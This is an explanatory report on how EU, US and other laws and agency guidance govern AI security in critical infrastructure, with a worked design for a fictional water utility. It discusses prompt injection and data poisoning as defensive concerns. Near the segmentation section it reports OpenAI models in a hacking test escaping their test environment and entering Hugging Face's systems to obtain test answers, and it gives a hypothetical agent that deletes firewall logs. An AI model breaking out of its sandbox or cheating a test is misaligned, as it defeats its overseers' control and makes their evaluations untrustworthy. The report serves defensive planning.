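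The exemption might also discourage improvements, since a vendor that redesigns an old model to resist new attacks could lose the exemption. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. That deadline would presumably apply to a city department that runs the waterworks, but it is less clear that it would apply to a company the city owns.

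The case for delay was still reasonable, because a duty to achieve "appropriate" cybersecurity is hard to meet or enforce when nobody has written down what is appropriate. But the new dates could bring the same problem back, because the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

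### What already binds operators

NIS2 applies whether or not an operator uses AI. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, drinking water and waste water. Banks largely follow a separate regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires some of them to test their systems with simulated attacks.

Article 21 of NIS2 requires organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the networks and information systems that they use. The measures must include risk analysis, incident handling, backups and crisis management, supply-chain security, secure purchasing and maintenance, access control, staff training, and checks on whether the measures work. Incident reporting is a separate duty. An operator's board must approve and oversee the measures, and national law must allow its members to be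 held liable for failures.

The maintenance model and the agent are information systems, so the utility has to include them in this work even though the AI Act largely doesn't cover them. A proper risk analysis would identify who can write to the data historian that the model learns from. Access control would cover what the agent's account may do. For supply-chain security, the utility has to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, which would include the agent's vendor, and how securely each one develops its products. The directive also takes an "all-hazards" approach, so it covers breakdowns and human error as well as attacks.

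NIS2 already imposes many of the duties people might expect from the AI Act, but it leaves the details to operators and national regulators. A utility could have an excellent NIS2 programme for its servers and passwords without ever testing its AI agent for prompt injection, and its inspector might not think to ask. Enforcement also started unevenly. Member states had to turn the directive into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not reported doing so in full.

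The CER Directive covers fewer organisations. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Each entity must assess its risks and take measures to prevent incidents, protect its sites, limit the damage, and recover. The directive leaves cybersecurity to NIS2, but it is useful for AI because it makes operators think about dependencies. For example, a designated utility that would struggle to run its pumps without a particular AI vendor ought to include losing that vendor in its risk assessment. The CER duties do not apply to banks and digital infrastructure, which have their own rules.

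### What suppliers owe under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell such a product in the EU with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must give it a secure default configuration, limit the ways an attacker could reach it, and protect it from unauthorised access. They must also list its software components, fix vulnerabilities promptly, and provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time.

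For operators, the Cyber Resilience Act is the part of EU law closest to secure-by-design. A utility buying a controller in 2028 should no longer have to bargain for basic protections such as sensible default settings. But five years of updates is short for a plant's equipment, though the manufacturer must set a longer period if it expects longer use. Products already on the market before the Act's start date are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

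The Act covers AI software sold as a product and cloud processing that a product needs to work. It generally does not cover a service that runs entirely in the cloud. The maintenance model would be a product if the utility installs it on site. The agent might be a pure cloud service, in which case the utility would have to rely on its contract and its own NIS2 work.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap where a high-risk AI system is also a product with digital elements. Such a system is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The vendor would still have to show that the system meets Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, for example that a pressure monitor works in a cold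 winter.

### Fines and standards

The maximum fines are large compared with the budgets of most utilities.

| Law | Who pays | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Provider or deployer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| NIS2, "essential" entities | Operator | At least €10 million or 2% |
| NIS2, "important" entities | Operator | At least €7 million or 1.4% |
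| Cyber Resilience Act, main security duties | Manufacturer | €15 million or 2.5% |
| CER Directive | Operator | Each country decides |

Each country sets its own maximum fines under NIS2, which must be at least as high as the directive's figures. Under the AI Act, a water company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover (€6 million). For smaller companies, the AI Act limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 staff that also stay below certain financial limits. Each country decides whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined under the AI Act.

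Standards will largely determine what an operator can expect from a vendor. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, including the one on cybersecurity, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

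Outside that programme, ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223, in January 2026. It sets baseline requirements in 13 principles, from design to disposal, and builds on a British code of practice. Unlike Article 15, it addresses the organisations that run AI as well as those that build it. They should, for example, adapt their recovery plans to attacks on AI, be able to restore a known good version of a system, and check their logs for signs of drift or poisoning.

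ETSI's baseline is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. It is still the most useful document of its kind for a utility that has to buy AI before December 2027. The utility could use its contracts for the maintenance model and the agent to require suppliers to follow the baseline, whatever the two systems' classification.

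## What do the United States and other countries require or recommend?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. An American operator's obligations for its AI depend mostly on its sector. A large grid company must follow detailed rules or face heavy fines, while a water utility must do little more than assess its risks and plan for emergencies. Montana has a short law covering AI systems that control infrastructure. Apart from the sector rules, nearly everything federal agencies have published on the subject is advice.

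### How the electricity rules reach AI

The strictest American rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk power system, which includes large power plants and high-voltage lines but not the local wires that serve homes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Regional bodies audit the companies, according to LMU's *NERC CIP* (2026), a set of teaching notes. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

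According to a practitioner's post on Energy Central, an industry website, most of the CIP standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor prohibit it, but utilities still can't use it wherever they want. The standards apply to a device based on the harm it could do, whatever software it runs. A programmable device is a "BES Cyber Asset" (BES stands for bulk electric system) if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The utility groups these devices into systems and rates each system as high, medium or low impact, depending largely on the facility it serves.

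Suppose a grid company's main control centre runs a model that forecasts demand minute by minute and sends new output targets to power stations. A corrupted forecast could unbalance the grid almost at once, so the server that runs the model is a BES Cyber Asset, probably in the high-impact category. The company must put the server behind a controlled network boundary and restrict who can log in. It must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, authorise and record configuration changes, and assess the server's vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. It also needs an incident response plan, tested at least every 15 months, and a plan for managing the risks of buying from the vendor.

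The other model ranks transformers for maintenance. It doesn't meet the 15-minute test because its mistakes take weeks to have an effect. But if the company installs it on the same protected network as the forecasting model, most of the same controls still apply, because an intruder could use it to reach other systems there. Almost none of them would apply if it were on the office network.

These rules protect the computer better than the model. They do not require anyone to test how the forecaster responds to manipulated readings. The configuration record must list items such as the operating system, installed software and open network ports, but not training data, and it is debatable whether retraining counts as a change. The company could therefore follow every rule and still retrain its forecaster on poisoned data.

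Cloud-hosted AI raises a different problem because the standards were written for equipment that the company controls and an auditor can inspect. FERC partly moved away from this model in March 2026, when it approved 11 revised standards to let companies adopt virtualization, in which one physical machine does the work of several (Federal Register, 2026). NERC is also considering a parallel "100-series" of standards. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies*, a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), describes the series as more flexible and better suited to cloud and third-party systems. Until NERC finishes such standards, a grid company will have trouble using a cloud-based LLM in its control room.

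The larger weakness is coverage, because most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now lies outside the medium- and high-impact categories, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026). Much of it belongs to smaller sites and outside companies, and attackers could combine many small compromises into a large one. Another FERC rule of March 2026, also in the Federal Register (2026), adds some protections for low-impact systems, including detection of malicious traffic.

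NERC mainly recommends ordinary security measures: multifactor authentication for remote logins, better patching and inventories, and protection for data that crosses public telephone networks. For a grid company that has not taken these steps, they are more urgent than red-teaming its forecasting model.

NERC could also decide which uses of AI are acceptable. The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body for control engineers, proposed "bright-line criteria" to help regulators make that decision for industrial control systems.

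### Pipelines, water and banks

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its pipeline directives after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021. They cover any IT or OT system whose compromise could disrupt a designated pipeline, so they would cover a model that detects leaks and triggers valve closures. The pipeline company must segment its networks, control access, monitor for intruders, and keep a tested incident response plan. It must also assess its defences through methods such as penetration testing and red-teaming. This is closer to a red-teaming duty than anything in the CIP standards, but the testers could test only the network and never attack the model.

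The fictional water utility would face far fewer requirements in the United States. The America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers and automated systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. A sensible assessment would include the maintenance model and the agent. But if the utility bought both a month after finishing an assessment, the next one would not be due for almost five years.

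In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within the year.

Regulators can also explain how an existing rule applies to AI, which takes less work than writing a new one. In an October 2024 letter, New York's Department of Financial Services told banks and insurers that its cybersecurity regulation already required them to consider AI in their risk assessments, including AI that they or their suppliers use. The department said the letter imposed no new requirements. After such a letter, inspectors and companies at least know that AI needs their attention.

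### Montana's law

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers, but one section covers infrastructure. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires a reasonable risk management policy from any organisation that uses a "critical" AI system to control a critical infrastructure facility, wholly or partly. The policy must take account of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an international standard (written in the statute as "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001) or another recognised framework.

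The section imposes a light duty on the operator to write a policy "after deploying the system". It sets no deadline, names no regulator and contains no penalty. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The section does not require the operator to follow the framework it considers or to test anything.

The law also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) classifies AI as critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but does not define that term. It excludes cybersecurity tools and AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment. It also excludes systems that answer questions or generate content in ordinary language, if their acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content.

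The water utility's maintenance model does not control the pumps, and it would probably be exempt anyway because it only does preparatory work for a planner's decision. The agent would probably be exempt because it is a language system. A model that set the chlorine dose at the treatment works would be much more likely to be covered.

As introduced, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) would have required operators to review and test their policy every year and to include a fallback for running the facility without the AI. Operators would also have needed to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The final text thus lost the parts most useful in an emergency, because a written policy does not enable an operator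 to take control of a dosing pump from a malfunctioning model.

Lawmakers in Ohio and New Hampshire have also proposed right-to-compute measures. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, but Montana's law is an unlikely target.

### What the executive orders ask of operators

Federal policy on AI in infrastructure has changed direction since 2024, but under both administrations it has been almost entirely voluntary for operators. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework that divided responsibility for safe AI among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The department asked operators to secure their systems, keep people involved in important decisions, and monitor how their AI performed. The framework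 came out of work begun under President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The revocation did not release operators from any duty, because the framework had always been voluntary.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a set of recommendations to federal agencies, kept much of the earlier approach to security. It said that AI in safety-critical uses should be secure by design and able to detect data poisoning and other attacks. It also recommended creating a centre for sharing information about AI threats to infrastructure and having CISA add AI to its incident response playbooks.

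Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June 2026. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs only federal officials and places no duty on infrastructure operators. CISA had 30 days to give operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to security tools, including, where appropriate, the most capable AI models. The Treasury had the same time to set up a clearinghouse, which operators may join voluntarily, to find software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches.

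The order also invites AI developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Developers and the government would choose those partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure. A power company chosen as a partner would get the same kind of early access as the members of Project Glasswing. But the order creates no enforceable rights and depends on available funds, so a small utility cannot insist on any of this help.

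The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July and uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to S&P Global (2026). *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the administration has also extended a scheme for Texas water systems to hospitals in South Carolina, which can get free cybersecurity assistance. This help may be more useful than more guidance to a hospital with two IT staff.

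The trade press made the June order, Executive Order 14409, sound more demanding than it is. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 26 August 2026) discusses how the order could reshape security standards for essential services and stresses its call for Binding Operational Directives. Despite their name, these directives bind only federal civilian agencies.

CISA issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June. It requires federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and lets them defer less dangerous ones, which CISA (2026) calls prioritising updates "based on risk". CISA's authority stops at the federal civilian executive branch, according to a CISA official quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals. CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to prioritise fixes in the same way. The directive does bind an operator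 that is itself a civilian agency, such as the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams.

Another order followed on 29 September, too late to be the one in Orton's article. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. So far, the order changes only terminology for operators, but a new definition could eventually affect them if agencies used it in contracts or rules.

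### The two NIST profiles

NIST has started two documents that could become the main American reference for operators that use AI. Each is a voluntary "profile" that applies one of NIST's general frameworks to a particular use.

The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI, and is for organisations of all kinds. For each outcome in the framework, such as keeping an inventory or restoring systems after an incident, it suggests what AI changes and how urgent the work is. For example, a utility that already lists its servers and software would add its AI models, agents and training data. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and planned to publish a fuller public draft after that.

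The infrastructure profile is at an earlier stage and would be more specific. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the concept note mentioned earlier, outlines its intended scope in under three pages. The profile would apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to old equipment, scattered sites and limited budgets, and emphasise resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life. It would also help operators state their requirements in a form that developers and suppliers can act on.

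NIST might ask for measures like the note's examples, which include AI agents whose guardrails have passed tests, monitoring systems hardened against manipulated inputs, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists an AI system's components. Another example is plant monitoring that watches for conditions outside "verified regions of validity", the range in which somebody has checked that the model works. For the utility's maintenance model, that could be the range of pump speeds and vibration in the vendor's tests. If new impellers pushed the readings outside that range, the system would warn staff that the rankings were no longer reliable. This would catch some model drift early.

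The concept note sets no requirements for operators, though NIST asked for their views. When NIST released it in April 2026, the agency was still inviting people to join a mailing list and discussion group, according to the web page that accompanies Sheh and Stanley. It wanted to hear about real uses of AI, gaps in existing guidance, and contradictions between documents. An operator buying AI now cannot wait for the finished profile, but it can adapt the examples for its tender documents.

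### How advice becomes hard to ignore

Advice becomes binding most directly through contracts, such as the water utility's purchase terms. For example, Directive 26-04 does not apply to federal contractors, but CISA told agencies to review the contracts of companies that support or operate their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The directive's requirements could then appear in those companies' next contracts. A large customer or insurer could also ask the water utility to accept similar terms.

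Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute. Montana's operators have to consider NIST's framework or an equivalent, even though NIST wrote it as advice. Texas gives companies an incentive instead. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects some defendants who discover their own violation through red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised AI framework such as NIST's. The Texas law covers matters such as discrimination and manipulation, so it does little for a power company, but legislators could use the same approach for infrastructure security.

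The last route is through the courts. Someone who sues an operator for negligence generally has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and published guidance helps to show what careful operators knew and did. In May 2026 CISA launched its CI Fortify initiative, telling operators to plan for a crisis in which telephone networks, the internet and vendors may be unreliable and intruders may already be in their OT. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) says the initiative is not binding but will be difficult to ignore after an incident, and could raise expectations in regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits.

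Suppose the water utility's cloud-based agent becomes unreachable during such a crisis, nobody can find the paper list of urgent repairs, and a district loses its water. A claimant's lawyer would presumably ask why the utility had ignored public advice to prepare for this. The utility would be in a much better position if it had considered the advice and recorded a good reason for choosing a different plan.

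Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The tugs had no working radio receivers, and few other tug owners supplied them. The court still held the owners liable, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A utility might therefore not be able to excuse its failure to test an AI agent by showing that other utilities had not tested theirs.

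How much weight a court would give to AI guidance in particular is largely an open question. Law firms that advise companies on compliance have some interest in stressing the legal risk, and publicly owned utilities may have partial immunity from lawsuits. The argument for holding an operator to the guidance is strongest for specific, cheap and widely known precautions, such as keeping a way to run the pumps without the model. A judge would find it hard to measure an operator against a general call for trustworthy AI.

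### Britain, Australia and South Korea

The United Kingdom has binding general security rules and a voluntary code for AI security. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their systems, including measures to limit the effect of incidents. The AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published by the government in January 2025, gives much more useful detail and formed the basis of the ETSI standard described earlier. It calls for organisations that run AI to test systems before deployment and maintain tested incident and recovery plans. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the 2018 regime to data centres, IT service companies and suppliers that regulators designate as critical, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.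 The bill has no separate security duties for AI, but a regulator could conceivably designate an AI vendor on which many operators depend.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires operators in sectors such as energy and water to run a risk management programme, follow one of several listed cybersecurity frameworks, and report on the programme every year with their board's approval. The government can also require incident response plans, exercises and vulnerability assessments for the small group of assets it declares to be "systems of national significance". These requirements don't mention AI specifically, but an AI system that could disrupt the service belongs in the risk programme. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, which leaves operators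 with voluntary guidance on AI.

South Korea has gone furthest towards the European approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines a category of "high-impact" AI that includes systems used in energy supply, drinking water and health care. Companies that develop such AI, or offer products or services that use it, must have a risk management plan, arrange human oversight and document their safety measures. A utility that only uses a vendor's maintenance model internally may therefore count as a user and have none of these duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. An older law on protecting information infrastructure probably matters more to operators, because it requires designated facilities to analyse their vulnerabilities every year and plan their protection.

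### The rules compared

In the table, "general" means that the instrument contains a duty that would cover an AI system without setting requirements specific to AI.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Binding on operators? | Secure design | Adversarial testing | Response planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, electricity | NERC CIP standards | Yes; the strictest rules cover high- and medium-impact systems | General | Vulnerability assessments only | General |
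| US, pipelines | TSA directives | Yes, if designated | General | General; may include red-teaming | General |
| US, water | America's Water Infrastructure Act | Yes, above 3,300 people served | No; risk assessment only | No | General |
| Montana | Right to Compute Act | Yes | No; AI risk policy only | No | No; removed from the bill |
| US, federal | Executive Order 14409 | No; directs agencies | No | No | No |
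| US, federal | NIST's two planned profiles | No | Recommended for AI | Recommended for AI | Recommended for AI |
| EU | AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, by the provider | Not expressly | Limited; suspend a risky system and report it |
| EU | NIS2 | Yes, through national law | General | Not expressly; must check that measures work | General |
| UK | 2018 Regulations | Yes | General | Not expressly | General |
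| UK | AI Cyber Security Code | No | Recommended for AI | Recommended for AI | Recommended for AI |
| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Yes | General | Vulnerability assessments, if the government requires them | General; a specific plan if the government requires it |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Mostly on AI providers | AI risk management plan | Not expressly | Not expressly |

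## What does secure-by-design mean for AI in a plant?

For an operator, making AI secure by design mostly means limiting what the AI can reach and making sure the plant can run without it. The most detailed official advice is in two voluntary joint guides. Nine agencies, including CISA, from seven countries published one of them, on AI in operational technology (OT), in December 2025. BP, several Australian infrastructure operators and five companies that sell network or security products contributed to it.

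Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the guide on AI agents in May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown counts more than 100 recommendations in it and notes that the guide is not law but may influence what regulators come to expect (*Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). Neither guide includes data on how well its measures work.

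The strictest advice in the guide from CISA and its partners is not to let language models make safety decisions in OT, because staff who trust a false answer could create unsafe conditions or damage equipment. The strictest advice in the guide from ASD's ACSC and its partners is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The agencies suggest classifying each of an agent's actions by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it, though they don't define "low-risk". Drafting a work order is low-risk by those criteria because a planner can delete the draft. Approving one is riskier because a crew may take a healthy pump apart before anybody notices the mistake.

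### Does the job need AI?

An operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. AI usually brings extra hardware, software and connections, and any of them can fail or give an attacker a way in. ASD's ACSC also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. For example, if the water utility's planners spend hours copying delivery dates out of emails, a web form for suppliers might save nearly as much time as AI would, and a date field, unlike an email, can't carry hidden instructions.

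CISA illustrates the decision to adopt AI with a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets its targets before it buys, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, so it can tell whether the AI was worthwhile. But the only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example omits the risk that the model will miss failures, including when an attacker causes it to. The target for false alarms is "rare", with no number. A utility that copies the example should add numerical limits for missed failures and false alarms.

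### Keeping the plant out of reach

When AI in the business network needs data from the plant, CISA recommends sending the data out to it, with no standing connection back into the plant. The strictest method is a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. An intruder who controls the AI then can't reach the plant through that link.

Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that attackers used scans to find Siemens controllers. A controller that can't be reached from the internet doesn't show up in scans like these.

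A diode does not protect against false data, because it passes on any readings that somebody has altered inside the plant. The data also remains sensitive after it leaves. CISA warns that network and logic diagrams stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and that a model trained on short-lived measurements, such as pressures and flows, may retain traces of them. Exporting a summary is therefore safer than exporting the full record whenever the summary is enough.

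Some data still has to enter the plant, such as a new version of a model. CISA wants these connections to use the plant's existing route for remote access, usually a closely monitored computer in a buffer zone between the office and plant networks. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), an OT buying guide from 12 agencies, recommends products that need the operator's approval before they open a two-way connection. This approval requirement gives some protection even if the firewall is misconfigured.

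Segmentation limits the damage when one of these barriers fails. In a hypothetical example from ASD's ACSC, an attacker compromises the scheduling tool of an agent that handles customer support tickets, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them.

Software barriers can also have flaws that a capable model can find. ASD (2026), the Australian intelligence agency that includes the cyber security centre, described a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to get the test answers. The case is a good argument for having several barriers, although OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards and an agent that reads supplier emails has no reason to attempt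 anything similar.

### Permissions, identity and approval

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. It is especially important for agents because a successful prompt injection lets the attacker use whatever permissions the agent has. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can change files anywhere on a company's computers. Somebody outside the IT team asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. With narrower permissions, the agent could not have deleted them, however it interpreted the request.

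The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. If five agents share an account, the operator can't tell from the logs which of them placed an order, and can't block one without blocking all five. For powerful actions, the agencies recommend credentials that are issued for a single task and expire afterwards, which makes a stolen key much less useful. Agents should also be limited to an approved list of tools and unable to change their own permissions.

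The system's designers or the operator should decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could use a hidden instruction to pass off a dangerous order as routine. The rule should be in ordinary software outside the model. At the water utility, for instance, the work-order system could require a planner's login before releasing any order.

### Safe bounds, logs and fallback

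Human approval is impractical when AI adjusts equipment every few seconds, and CISA warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. Engineers can instead limit what the AI is able to do. Suppose a model at a treatment works requests a chlorine dose *m*, and engineers have set a lowest safe dose *L* and a highest safe dose *U*. The controller applies the dose

*u* = min(*U*, max(*L*, *m*)).

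If the model requests ten times the normal dose, the water gets only the upper limit, *U*. The limits must be in a controller that the model cannot reprogram. The limits don't catch smaller errors, so an attacker could hold the dose at the lower limit, *L*, for weeks. A separate chlorine sensor and an alarm for long periods near either limit would help.

For a model that only gives advice, CISA suggests statistical process control, which raises an alarm when the model's output falls outside its normal range. Suppose the utility's maintenance model flags an average of 4 pumps a week, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A common rule sets the alarm limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at 8.5 and −0.5. Nine flagged pumps in a week would set off the alarm, but a poisoned model that flagged none would not, because the count cannot go below zero. The utility could catch such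 a model by regularly giving it old recordings of failing bearings and checking that it still flags them.

Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs, with timestamps, under an identity that can't be mistaken for a person's or an ordinary machine's. ASD's ACSC adds that agents should have no write access to logs, so that an attacker who controls an agent can't use it to erase evidence. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are often huge and repetitive, which makes it hard to find the important entries.

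The last measure is a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control. CISA recommends setting the thresholds for triggering it in advance and working out how to bypass or replace the AI. Without a threshold, staff may argue about whether the model is failing while it continues to run.

For anything that runs around the clock, conventional automation is usually a better fallback than manual control, which needs available staff who still remember how to do it. In a SANS survey reported by The IT Nerd, few respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual control for long. To preserve these skills, CISA suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses (an experienced fitter can often hear a bad bearing).

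### What to demand from suppliers

Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so an operator could acquire AI without deciding to. The AI may also need an internet connection to work. CISA advises operators to make six demands of their suppliers.

| Demand | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of any AI in the product | A new pump controller contains a model that nobody at the utility has assessed |
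| A software bill of materials, and details of where the AI models come from and run | The utility can't tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it |
| Notice of signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately | Another customer finds a dangerous recommendation, but the utility never hears of it |
| Limits on how the supplier uses and stores data | The supplier trains products for other customers on the utility's plant data |
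| Operation on site or without a constant cloud link | A broken cable or a supplier's outage stops the system |
| The ability to switch AI features off | The utility has to keep a faulty model running or lose the whole device |

The demand for notice fills a gap in ordinary security practice. Software companies routinely announce flaws in their code, but a model that recommends running a pump dry may have no such flaw, so the usual announcements might not cover it.

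A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a software product. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, sets out what the list should contain. Each new version of the software should have its own SBOM. Where information is missing, the SBOM should show whether its author doesn't know it or is withholding it. When researchers find a flaw in a common software library, a utility with complete SBOMs can search them and quickly rule out products that don't contain that library. SBOMs are useful only if somebody searches them, which generally requires software that can read them.

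An ordinary SBOM leaves out much of what matters about AI. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of additions. They include the models in the system and the earlier models they came from, the datasets, the outside services that receive data, and how the system uses customers' data.

Another addition is a hash of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from its file. The utility can calculate the fingerprint of the file it installed and compare it with the supplier's. A mismatch means the file has changed since the supplier listed it. But a match does not show the model is safe, because an attacker may have poisoned it before the supplier calculated the fingerprint.

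SBOMs work less well for cloud services such as the utility's agent. The utility never receives the model file, so it has nothing to check. CISA also notes that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but they don't have to give it to customers.

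### When the supplier refuses

A national grid company can expect suppliers to answer demands like these, but a small water utility may be refused and offered only a standard contract. It can still ask the questions in CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025), a fact sheet based on *Secure by Demand* that explains why each question matters. Written answers make it easier to compare suppliers, even if none of them will change the contract.

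The utility can enforce some of the demands itself. During a trial, it can disconnect the product from the internet and see whether it still works. It can limit the supplier's use of data by withholding the sensitive parts. It can also put its own firewall or diode in front of the product, but should first check that this won't void the warranty, as CISA advises in *Secure by Demand*.

A small buyer cannot find out for itself what a model was trained on or what has gone wrong at other customers' sites, so it should use its limited bargaining power to get disclosure and notice of unsafe behaviour. Utilities that buy together are more likely to get both.

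If the supplier still refuses, the utility can buy a version without AI or give the product a less important job. A maintenance model of unknown origin might be acceptable to supplement regular inspections, but not to replace them. CISA also recommends products that use open standards and that local engineering firms are allowed to support. Both make it easier to replace a supplier that proves unreliable or goes out of business.

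### The water utility's design

To apply this advice, the fictional water utility could run its maintenance model on a separate server in the plant, using an account that can read the historian but not change it. Every hour the server would write the pump ranking to a small file, and a diode would pass the file to a computer that the business network can read. The file would contain pump numbers, ranks and the time, but no sensor readings. If the latest file were more than three hours old, the planner's screen would mark the ranking as out of date.

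CISA recommends regularly updating models with new data, which counters drift but can also introduce poisoned records. The utility therefore sends the vendor a dated copy of the data and keeps one itself. Before installing the new version, an engineer tests it and the old one on the same recordings. The utility keeps the old version in case it has to revert.

The utility splits its agent in two, because ASD's ACSC recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls where one passes work to another. The "reader" is a language model with no tools. It turns each supplier message into a form with fixed fields for the part number, quantity, delivery date and bulletin number. Ordinary software checks the form. The "drafter" never sees the original message. It drafts a work order from the form, the pump ranking and the parts catalogue.

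| | Maintenance model | Supplier-message agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Historian | Reader: supplier mailbox. Drafter: checked forms, ranking file, parts catalogue |
| Can write | Ranking file | Reader: forms. Drafter: draft work orders |
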